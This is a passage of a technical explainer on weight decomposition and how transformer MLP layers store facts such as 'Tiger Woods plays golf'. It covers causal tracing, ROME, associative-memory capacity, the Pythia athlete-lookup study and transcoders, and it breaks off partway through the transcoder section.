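# Weight decomposition methods for finding the parameters that store a single fact

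## Facts, weights and what a fact-specific component would be

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed. Good predictions depend on general patterns, such as grammar, and also on specific facts. The rules of English don't determine that "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" should be followed by "golf", so a model that completes the sentence correctly must store the link between Woods and golf somewhere in its weights.

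A fact, in this setting, is an association between a subject (Tiger Woods), a relation (plays the sport of) and an answer (golf) that the model must have memorised. Weight decomposition methods split a model's weights into parts, in the hope that each part does one recognisable job. For stored facts this is a lot to hope for, because one part would have to hold the golf fact and nothing else, so that removing it would remove the fact and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Nobody knows yet whether such parts exist in real models.

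### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at a token's position the residual stream. If h is that total, one layer computes

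h_after = h_before + a + m

where a comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information from one position to another, and m comes from the MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the MLP layer computes

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is the residual stream at that position. The matrix W_in turns x into a longer vector of neuron values. The nonlinearity σ pushes negative values to roughly zero and lets large positive ones through. W_out turns the result back into a vector of the original length. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

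The quantities in these formulas that vary with the text (h, a, m and the neuron values) are activations. The matrices are weights, which are the same for every text. An activation can show that "golf" is present at some point while the model processes a sentence about Woods, but not which of the millions of numbers in the matrices produced it.

The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product u vᵀ of two vectors. Multiplying it by an input x gives u scaled by v·x, which measures how far x points along v. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and most of the difficulty of weight decomposition lies in choosing among them.

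Each neuron pairs a read vector in W_in with a write vector in W_out, which makes it a natural candidate for a fact-specific component, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features or computations than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. For example, suppose a matrix stores two associations, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where the read vectors v₁ and v₂ have length one. When the input is v₁, the output is u₁ + (v₁·v₂)u₂. The second term is interference, which is small if v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular. A space of many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

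To find out what a part does, researchers ablate it. They set it to zero, shrink it, or swap in its value from another prompt, and see how the output changes. A common yardstick for the change is the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

in which p(t) is the probability of token t before the ablation, q(t) the probability after it, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablation cuts "golf" from 0.6 to 0.06 and the other tokens take up the slack in proportion. Then D is about 1.04. An ablation that left "golf" alone but scrambled the rest of the prediction would also raise D, which makes it a better alarm for side effects than the probability of the answer.

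### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions and zeroed chosen layers to trace how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from a subject to an answer. They describe three steps. Early MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. In GPT-J, the vector for Joe Montana, a quarterback, decodes to tokens such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" well before the model produces an answer.

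A team at Google DeepMind traced the same route in more detail, using prompts almost identical to the Woods one. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport it already predicted correctly. (Golf appeared only in the worked example at the start of each prompt.) If their account also holds for Woods, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings "Tiger" to the position of "Woods", so that one vector holds both names. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the pair of names into a description of the person, from which the sport can be read. Later, a few attention heads, especially one in layer 16, copy the sport from "Woods" to the final "of", where the model turns it into a prediction.

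The team checked this by removing other parts of the model. When they replaced the late layers with a linear readout, the model still got 98% of the athletes right. When they also removed the text before the name and the attention from layer 2 onwards, the MLP layers up to layer 6 were enough for 85%, and adding further MLP layers raised this to 94%. Several MLP layers in sequence therefore seem to perform the lookup, and it happens whether or not the prompt is about sport.

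The relation and the subject also take effect at different depths. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into another and recorded how the answer changed. Copying from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital switched the answer to "French" from the middle layers on. Copying from a prompt about the capital of Japan did not switch it to "Tokyo" until 10 to 16 layers later, across four models. Over the same early layers, swapping the activation at the country's own token succeeded 90 to 100% of the time. The information about the subject is therefore present at the subject's token from the start but reaches the last token late.

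This relay is a simplification. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer, so a model may not recall a fact through a single path. Some answers also change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) treats recall as a selection among competing facts, with a stated year helping to determine which one is valid. Woods's sport is therefore an easier case than an athlete's team, which can change from year to year.

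### Earlier searches for stored facts

Before anyone tried to split up the weights, researchers looked for facts mainly by intervening on activations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores a single activation from the first run to measure how much of that probability comes back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring contributions from MLP layers recovered 6.6 points at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention. Causal tracing therefore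 locates a point in the computation that the fact passes through, but researchers have to infer which weights put it there.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that store a fact in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by raising its value from zero to its actual level and adding up the effect on the correct answer's probability, then kept the high scorers that recurred across many wordings of the same fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, and setting them to zero cut the correct answer's probability by 29%. The small number is less impressive because Dai and colleagues tuned the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five. A 29% cut also leaves most of the fact intact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, so the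 neurons weren't exclusive to one fact.

The third method changes the weights themselves. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is also the work of Meng and colleagues. It treats W_out in one MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron values at the subject's last token, averaged over different preceding texts, and an optimisation finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is

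W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

with Λ proportional to v − Wk, and with C, a matrix of statistics about typical keys, keeping the disturbance to other memories small. What Meng and colleagues then measure is how far the change spreads. In GPT-2 XL the new, false answer beat the true one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4% of rephrasings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, which should not change, the model still preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before.

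A successful edit doesn't prove that the old fact was stored in the edited matrix. The formula uses only Wk, the layer's whole output for the subject, and doesn't identify the part of W that produced the old answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) also found that how well an edit works is a poor guide to where the fact is stored.

### Five conditions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what it would mean for some piece of the weights to be the golf fact. It treats all the weights of a model as one long vector θ. If the model uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, that mechanism may involve many neurons in many layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that it is still one vector in the same space as θ. Changing the weights along that vector alters the output when the model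 uses the fact, and removing the vector has no effect when the model doesn't use it.

Weight decomposition methods require that the components add up to the weights, that few of them be necessary on any one input, and that each be simple. Bushnaq and colleagues also require that the unnecessary components be removable in any combination. Applied to a single fact, these requirements on the whole decomposition give five conditions on a component.

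1. It is part of the actual weights, in the sense that it and the other components sum to θ.
2. The model needs it to recall the fact.
3. The model needs it under every wording of the fact.
4. On all other inputs, removing it does no harm.
5. It contains no more machinery than the fact requires.

The first condition excludes components taken from a second network trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does. That network may have a distinct unit for Woods and golf even if the original has nothing like it. But the condition alone excludes almost nothing, because any vector can be one component and the rest of θ the other, and the two will sum to θ. The whole model, taken as one component, meets the first three conditions, but the fourth and fifth rule it out.

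A component can be more or less necessary for a fact, and redundancy can hide that it is needed at all. If two components each supply "golf" and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so testing components one at a time would wrongly count both as unneeded. A milder version of this is likely if contributions add up as Chughtai and colleagues describe, since removing one may lower the probability of "golf" but leave it as the top prediction. Components can also cancel out by pushing the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one alone does harm but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as necessary in that case, which is why they require that a component can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination with other unneeded components without harm before it counts as unneeded.

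We also have to decide which wordings count as prompts for the same fact. "Tiger Woods is a professional player of" counts as the same fact as the original prompt, but "The most famous player in golf is" does not, at least for this purpose, because it goes from the sport to the player. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits associations in only one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits.

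A component could contain both the golf link and a block of weights that never affects any output, and it would still meet the first four conditions. Rank is one measure of this excess machinery. Braun and colleagues penalise components that spread over more ranks or layers than they need, and Bushnaq and colleagues build components from rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single matrix. But a fact component doesn't have to be rank-one. If Pythia's lookup is typical, the golf fact may need pieces in several MLP layers.

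### Fact, entity, relation, answer, token

A component that matters for "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" need not be about the fact. It could serve the entity, meaning everything the model has stored about Woods. It could serve the relation, and matter for any question about an athlete's sport, or the answer, and matter whenever golf comes up. It could even respond to nothing more than the token "Woods". On the original prompt all five kinds look the same, and only other prompts separate them:

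| Prompt | Fact | Entity | Relation | Answer | Token "Woods" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger Woods plays the sport of | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Tiger Woods was born in the state of | – | needed | – | – | needed |
| Kobe Bryant plays the sport of | – | – | needed | – | – |
| Rory McIlroy plays the sport of | – | – | needed | needed | – |
| James Woods is famous as an | – | – | – | – | needed |

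*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), the source of the Woods prompt, tests parameter decomposition on GPT-2 with two sentences. The same question applies to that test.

There is decent evidence for parts that serve an entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond steadily to one name whatever the prompt asks about it. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. Of 200 neurons, each for a different well-known entity, 131 showed a similarly specific effect. The evidence from the other six models was weaker. Multiplying by −3 is also harsher than removal, since it reverses the neuron's usual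 output, so the 131 don't automatically meet the second condition. These neurons also give access to a person or a place, not to one fact about them.

Dai and colleagues zeroed the write vectors of the 20 neurons that turned up most often across place-of-birth facts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose 107% on place-of-birth facts and 1% on other relations. This is consistent with the neurons being shared by a whole class of facts.

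An entity neuron and a fact component can even be the same piece of the weights, cut differently. Suppose, to simplify, that a neuron responds only to Woods and writes a vector u that is the sum of a golf direction, a California direction and so on. If v is what W_out reads from that neuron, then

u vᵀ = u_golf vᵀ + u_California vᵀ + …

and every term on the right is a rank-one matrix with the same read direction. The golf term is needed when the question is about sport and can go when it is about birthplace. By the fourth and fifth conditions the separate terms are the better components. The neuron's activation can't decide the matter, because it is equally high at every mention of Woods, whichever attribute the rest of the sentence calls for.

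## How an MLP can store many facts in the same weights

Nobody knows how a trained model stores a given fact, so when a method proposes a component for that fact, we have no right answer to compare it with. It helps to start with memories that people have built by hand. We know how these store each fact, so we can check whether one component per fact is possible and what such a component looks like.

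### A memory made of outer products

The simplest of these memories is a single matrix, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. Each subject has a key, a vector kᵢ that might stand for Tiger Woods, and each answer has a value, a vector vᵢ that might stand for golf. The builder takes the outer product of value and key for every fact and adds them all up:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Researchers call this a Hebbian memory, after Donald Hebb's theory that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. If all the vectors have length one, multiplying W by the key of fact j gives

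Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

The vⱼ at the front is the right answer, and the rest is interference from all the other facts.

Perpendicular keys would produce no interference, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 of them, so the matrix would use 590,000 weights to hold just 768 facts. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that strictly perpendicular vectors fall short of the best capacity, while random ones let the number of facts grow almost in proportion to the number of weights.

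Suppose the keys and values are random unit vectors in d dimensions. A language model scores each possible answer by its dot product with the output, so the memory doesn't have to return vⱼ exactly, as long as vⱼ scores higher than the other values. vⱼ scores about 1, and a wrong value vₗ scores roughly Σᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ)(vᵢ·vₗ). The dot product of two random unit vectors is around 1/√d, so each product in the sum is around 1/d. With F facts there are about F such products, with random signs, so the sum is around √F/d.

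That is the typical wrong score, but the right answer has to beat the highest one. The largest of F draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. Recall therefore starts to break down when

(√F/d) √(2 ln F) = 1, which is the same as F = d²/(2 ln F)

For d = 768 this gives about 28,700 facts.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this is the true limit for random Gaussian vectors as d grows. Some matrix recalls every fact when d² is above 2F ln F by any fixed fraction, and no matrix does when d² is below it by any fixed fraction.

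The plain sum of outer products doesn't reach the limit. The right answer's score also fluctuates by about √F/d, so across the F facts the lowest right-answer score is well below 1, and it still has to exceed the highest wrong-answer score for that fact. Allowing for both doubles the effect of the noise, which changes the 2 in the formula to an 8 and cuts the capacity to about 8,200 facts. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum recalls every fact up to that point. Beyond it, failures increase gradually, and by the same bell-curve estimate the sum would still get about 60% of 28,700 facts right.

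Barnfield and colleagues reach the full capacity by storing most facts as a plain sum and reserving a small block of coordinates to correct the facts that come out wrong. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) examines the optimal matrices instead. The right answers' scores vary widely in the plain sum, but in an optimal matrix they sit just above the level that the strongest competitor reaches, so none of the matrix's strength goes to raising scores that were already high enough. At moderate sizes, trained matrices store somewhat more than the formula predicts, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would put the limit for d = 768 closer to 42,000.

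Subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ from the weights removes one fact. On the key kⱼ, the score of vⱼ drops from about 1 to about 0, and some unrelated value scores highest. On any other key kₗ, the output changes by (kⱼ·kₗ)vⱼ, a vector of length about 0.036 that is almost perpendicular to the right answer vₗ, so the score of vₗ changes by only about 0.001. Near capacity the interference is already around 0.22, so this change is negligible for almost every other fact.

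These terms meet the five conditions very well. They sum to the weights, each is necessary for its own fact and has little effect on other facts, and none could be simpler than a rank-one matrix. Whether a term works for every wording depends on whether every wording produces the same key. Removing other terms at random is also fairly safe because it mostly reduces interference, though an adversary could choose the terms so that the remaining interference all favours one wrong answer. The terms do this well even with 28,700 facts in a matrix of rank at most 768, or about 37 terms per unit of rank, so superposition alone doesn't rule out fact-specific components.

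Training could plausibly produce something similar. In a single-matrix memory, W affects the prediction for fact j only through Wkⱼ, so each gradient step on that fact adds some vector times kⱼᵀ to W. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that one step on a simple loss yields the Hebbian sum exactly. If the keys stay fixed, later steps of plain gradient descent change only the vector multiplying each kⱼᵀ. In a real MLP layer, the keys change too, because training also updates the matrix that produces them.

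Real keys aren't random either. Suppose the keys for Tiger Woods and Rory McIlroy overlap by 0.5, which is plausible for two famous golfers. Both facts have the value v_golf, so removing the Woods term also subtracts 0.5 v_golf from the output for McIlroy. Whether that changes McIlroy's answer depends on how large its margin was, but removing the Woods term would no longer be harmless on other inputs.

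### From one matrix to an MLP

In an MLP layer, W_out can serve as the outer-product memory, with the neuron values as its keys, as in ROME. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use this to write down a working MLP without any training. They fill two matrices A and G with random numbers and define

φ(x) = Ax ⊙ Gx

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This gives m neuron values for each input x. The layer's output is

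MLP(x) = Bφ(x), with B = Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ

So B is again a sum with one outer product per fact, and A and G contain no facts. Many current models have similar gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of neuron values but first pass one set through a nonlinear function.

The random first half does something useful. Up to a constant factor, the dot product φ(kᵢ)·φ(x) approximates (kᵢ·x)². A key's match with itself stays at 1, but an accidental overlap of 0.036 shrinks to 0.0013. Different facts therefore get in each other's way much less, apart from an approximation error that falls as the number of neurons m rises. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues show that the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one, satisfies

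margin ≥ 1 − C√(F ln F/(md))

for some constant C. The margin stays positive if md is larger than a fixed multiple of F ln F, so the number of weights that the layer needs grows in proportion to F log F. This is the single-matrix formula with md in place of d². A wider hidden layer can thus hold more facts even if the residual stream stays the same size.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues use a counting argument in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* to show that storing F facts takes a number of weights at least proportional to F log F, assuming a fixed number of bits per weight. There are F^F ways to assign one of F answers to each of F keys, so it takes F log F bits to specify which assignment the memory holds.

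In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that the number of facts a single matrix or an MLP can store is proportional to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in the attention layer's value matrices instead of the MLP, so a search confined to MLP layers could miss some of them.

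Garcia and colleagues improved their construction by replacing the random matrices with matrices fitted to the particular keys and values by least squares. Even this version needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. The gap narrows to at most a factor of three inside a one-layer transformer, where attention has to pick the key out of a string of irrelevant tokens and passes the MLP a slightly noisy copy. In that setting, the MLP is usable only when its margins are well above zero.

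Similar keys make facts harder to store in an MLP, as they do in a single matrix. Garcia and colleagues find that an MLP needs more parameters when keys cluster, when values cluster, and especially when the facts that a query activates by accident also have the answers that are easiest to confuse. Storing which sport golfers play is a mild case, since the accidental matches mostly push towards the right answer, but storing their birthplaces would be harder.

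### Storage without a separate place for each fact

In the Hebbian MLP, the builder adds facts one at a time, while other constructions fit them all at once. Dugan and colleagues also begin with a random matrix G, which sets how strongly each neuron passes its signal on. With G fixed, the output is a linear function of the entries of another matrix A, so each fact imposes a few linear equations on A. Solving all the equations together gives a matrix that stores every fact, and almost every entry of that matrix depends on every fact.

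Each fact still has a vector in parameter space, because the solution of a linear system is a sum of contributions, one for each constraint. The golf fact's contribution is a matrix that produces golf's target on Woods's key and exactly zero on all the other stored keys. Subtracting it would erase the golf fact and leave the rest untouched, even more cleanly than in the Hebbian sum. Because the matrix has to cancel out on every other key, it can spread over the whole of A, usually has a high rank, and would change if someone added another athlete to the list. It meets the first four conditions, at least on the stored keys, but it is hard to claim that it uses no more machinery than the fact requires.

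A network hand-coded in July 2026 has no such vector. It memorises random pairs of tokens, each with a random label. We can think of one pair as "Tiger" and "Woods", with the label "golf". Its designers assign several neurons to each label, and different labels share neurons. They choose the weights so that all of golf's neurons are off whenever the label is golf.

Suppose the label "golf" is assigned neurons 3, 17 and 40, and its score is minus the sum of their values. All three are off for Tiger Woods and any other golfer, so the score is zero. For a basketball player, with some luck, at least one of the three is on, which makes the score for golf negative. The right label has the highest score, exactly zero, as long as every wrong label has at least one active neuron.

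To set the weights into neuron 17, the designers list every fact whose label uses it. They give a weight of −1 to the most common first tokens and the most common second tokens in the list. If neither token of a fact on the list has a weight of −1, both get 0. All remaining tokens get +1. The two weights for any fact on the list then add up to zero or less, so the neuron stays off for that fact.

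No weight in this network is specific to a single fact. For example, a weight of −1 from "Tiger" to neuron 17 keeps that neuron off for every listed fact that begins with "Tiger", whatever its label. To remove the fact that Tiger Woods plays golf, an edit would have to turn on one of golf's neurons for that pair, but the weights that keep those neurons off also do so for other facts. In some cases, changing a particular weight might do little damage to the other facts, but the design does not guarantee that such a weight exists.

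Capacity here is the number of facts a network of model dimension d can memorise, with the other dimensions scaled to match. If capacity were exactly proportional to the number of weights, it would grow as d². At 90% accuracy, the fitted exponent was 1.93 for the hand-coded networks and 1.97 for the trained ones, so they scale almost equally well, but the hand-coded networks held about 9.7 times fewer facts than the trained ones. At 100% accuracy, the gap was larger and grew with network size, reaching about 27 times.

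Training only the output weights while keeping the hand-coded input weights reduced the shortfall to a factor of about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy. The fitted exponents were 2.04 and 2.09, compared with 1.97 and 2.04 for full training. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from crude output weights.

The trained networks also had more spread-out weights, and they seemed to mark a label by switching neurons on rather than off. Soon afterwards, AI agents working on the same problem found hand-coded solutions that perform about as well as trained networks. Two quite different schemes could store the same number of facts, so equal capacity doesn't show how trained networks store them. The designers have since set the agents to look for solutions whose weights also resemble those of trained networks.

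Facts can be edited successfully without each having its own part of the MLP. Garcia and colleagues edited a small transformer that had learned who wrote which book by replacing its entire MLP with one that stored the revised list. When they changed a tenth of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether edits work, carry over to rephrasings and leave other facts unchanged, while the best existing editing method scored 0.550.

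### The budget of one GPT-2 matrix

The W_out matrix in one layer of GPT-2 small is 768 by 3,072 and has 2,359,296 weights. A rank-one matrix of that shape needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so by parameter count alone, W_out is equivalent to about 614 rank-one matrices.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of the USA, and found that the models store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when the parameters are rounded to 8 bits each. Other estimates are higher. Liu (2026), in *Memory 2*, measured about 2.4 bits per parameter for a two-layer MLP but doesn't know why. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

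At 2 bits per parameter, the matrix can store 4.7 million bits. A fact that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, so the matrix could store about 470,000 such facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 850,000. Both numbers are upper limits, because the matrix in a real model also does other computation and because the estimates come from networks that researchers had trained to store as much as they could.

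The best possible single-matrix memory, at F ln F = d²/2, stores 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per weight when every fact has its own answer. Trained language models store nearly three times as many bits per weight.

A list with one rank-one component for each of the 470,000 facts would contain 1.8 billion numbers, roughly 770 times as many as the matrix it decomposes. A method that learns each component from scratch would need far more parameters than the model, and a method that looks for the shortest description of the matrix would never produce such a list.

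The list takes far fewer bits if the keys and values are already known. The builder of a Hebbian memory has tables of both and only needs to record which key goes with which value. That takes 10 bits per fact, which brings the total back to 4.7 million bits. For a trained model, we can find the key for a known subject by running the model on a name such as "Tiger Woods" and reading the neuron values. But we would still have to list every subject the model knows. We would also have to work out what this layer writes for each value, such as golf, which may not look much like the vector for "golf" at the model's output.

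The list also isn't unique. With only two facts,

v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = ½(v₁ + v₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ + ½(v₁ − v₂)(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ

and both sides are a sum of two rank-one matrices. The left side has one term per fact, while each term on the right mixes the two. The matrix itself gives no reason to prefer either. The singular value decomposition settles the question by requiring perpendicular directions, but stored keys overlap, so its directions generally mix facts as well.

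When the sum has more terms than the matrix's rank, we have a lot of freedom in choosing them. For any 470,000 keys that together span the 3,072 input dimensions, we can find values that make the outer products sum exactly to the matrix. Each value has 768 numbers, so there are 361 million unknowns and only 2.36 million equations, which leaves infinitely many solutions. This is true even if the keys come from the names of 470,000 people who don't exist.

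A theorem of Garcia and colleagues gives a concrete example. Take any MLP and a list of F inputs xᵢ. Let yᵢ be the layer's output on xᵢ and φ(xᵢ) its neuron values, and let S be the average of the matrices φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. As long as S has an inverse,

W_out = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ(S⁻¹φ(xᵢ))ᵀ

This splits a trained matrix exactly, with one term for each stored fact. But the algebra works equally well for inputs that have nothing to do with stored facts, so an exact split doesn't by itself show that each term is where the matrix stores a fact.

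The terms are also nearly useless as fact components. On its own input, term i supplies a share φ(xᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹φ(xᵢ)/F of the output yᵢ, and the average of these shares over all F facts is exactly m/F. With 3,072 neurons and 470,000 facts, that average is 0.65%. The terms for other subjects would typically supply the other 99% of the output for Tiger Woods, so removing the Woods term would change almost nothing. The average term therefore fails the second condition, that the model needs the component to recall the fact.

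Facts that share an answer raise a different problem. If the matrix stores 300 golfers as a Hebbian sum, their terms add up to

v_golf(k₁ + k₂ + … + k₃₀₀)ᵀ

which is a single rank-one matrix. We could still subtract v_golf k_Woodsᵀ and erase only the Woods fact, so a fact-specific component exists here. But one golf component is far shorter than 300 golfer components and works just as well for recall. A method that prefers a small number of simple parts has every reason to return the golf component and stop there. To get any further, it would have to give weight to the fact that a sentence about Woods uses only one of the 300 keys.

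### Athletes and sports in Pythia

*Fact Finding* (Google DeepMind, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to work out how a trained model looks up facts. It examines how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The lookup happens in MLP layers 2 to 6, which turn the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector into a representation of the sport. The team mostly failed to find out how the layers do this.

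A neuron can act as an AND gate. If one input is 1 for "Michael" and another is 1 for "Jordan", a neuron that adds them, subtracts 1 and cuts off negative values will fire only when both are present. A simple first hypothesis involving superposition is that each neuron does this for several athletes and outputs all the facts the model stores about each of them. The correct facts would then add up across many neurons, and the errors would average out.

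If this were true, the five layers would work without using one another's results. The team blocked the connections between pairs of layers by replacing what one layer passed to the other with its average. Performance dropped considerably, most of all when the blocked connection started at layer 2.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact the model knows about an athlete. The team found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan, ablated every neuron in the five layers one at a time, and measured how the effects correlated between each pair of facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

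That result is mildly encouraging for finding fact-specific components, since different facts about one person seem to use different neurons. But it doesn't show that any neuron is specific to one fact. A neuron that matters for Jordan's sport but not his draft year might matter for every other basketball player too.

A more intricate test looked at where the AND happens. For a quantity f that depends on the name, the team calculated

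f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) − f(other first name, Jordan) + f(other first name, other surname)

using averages over other names. The result is zero if f just adds up separate contributions from the two names, and positive if f responds to the combination. Neurons that write directly to the attention head that later copies the sport accounted for only about 23% of the effect, taking the median over athletes. The rest came from combinations that earlier layers had already worked out. The team had to make many judgement calls in setting up this test and warns against leaning on it too heavily, but it agrees with the other two.

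The team's alternative was "hash and lookup". Early layers might scramble each full name into a vector almost perpendicular to all the others, and later layers could then match the scrambled names to sports. Scrambling would help because "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" look similar in the raw input, but their shared name doesn't help predict their sports. A neuron that reads the raw input linearly and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The Hebbian MLP is a pure example of this design, in which A and G scramble the input and B is the lookup table.

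The strong form of this hypothesis was also false. If the early layers only scrambled names, a classifier could not read the sport from their output. But a simple classifier predicted the sport with 50% accuracy from the raw sum of the two names, compared with 33% by chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for athletes the model had learned about than for made-up combinations of their names, so these layers had learned something about which names go together.

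Most of the layers break up the linear structure of names. If they preserved it, the average of the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, but the two averages were far apart. The two stages could still be mixed, with some knowledge about sports already present in the scrambling stage, but the team found this very hard to test.

They did find one fairly readable part, a neuron in layer 5 that tends to fire more for baseball players. Its activation is higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. This is roughly what the golf component above would look like in a single neuron, because it supports an answer that many athletes share. But the neuron also fires in some text about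 cricket and on the word "External" in "External Links".

The team thinks it failed because memorisation offers nothing to interpret. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett plays baseball. No rule connects the facts, so the layers have no reason to compute meaningful intermediate quantities. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret.

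This seems right about intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that the weights can't be split up by fact. The Hebbian memory has no meaningful intermediate steps either, yet its facts can be separated cleanly once one has the keys. Someone who studied it one coordinate at a time would find that every coordinate takes part in thousands of facts, and might well give up. The Google DeepMind team looked at neurons, layers and the connections between them, but didn't search for directions in parameter space that span all three. They were also short of data, with 1,500 athletes to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons.

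Later work hasn't closed the gap. Yona and colleagues found neurons that each serve a whole person or place. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes small networks that learned a random table of zeros and ones, in which a row might stand for a person and a column for a question about them. The trained networks spread the table over all their neurons. Each neuron contributes a nearly rank-one table that covers many rows and columns, and the entries are correct only when all the contributions are added. These networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as Allen-Zhu and Li found in language models. The best scheme the experimenter devised by hand stored 1.58.

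## Transcoders: replacing an MLP layer with readable units

The Google DeepMind team tried to work out how an MLP layer looks up an athlete's sport by studying the layer's neurons, and mostly couldn't. An alternative is to study a transcoder, a second, much wider network trained to turn the layer's input into the layer's output while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. These units, called latents, often have a recognisable meaning even where the neurons don't. For stored facts, it matters whether any latent stands for a single fact, and whether such a latent would correspond to anything in the original weights.

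### From input to loss

The usual form of the method comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Let x be the vector that the MLP layer receives at one token. The transcoder's encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row i of W_enc is the direction eᵢ that latent i reads. Its activation zᵢ is positive only if x points far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then computes

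TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ that latent i writes, so the output is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

So far this is just another MLP layer with more neurons. What makes the latents readable, if anything does, is the training loss

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

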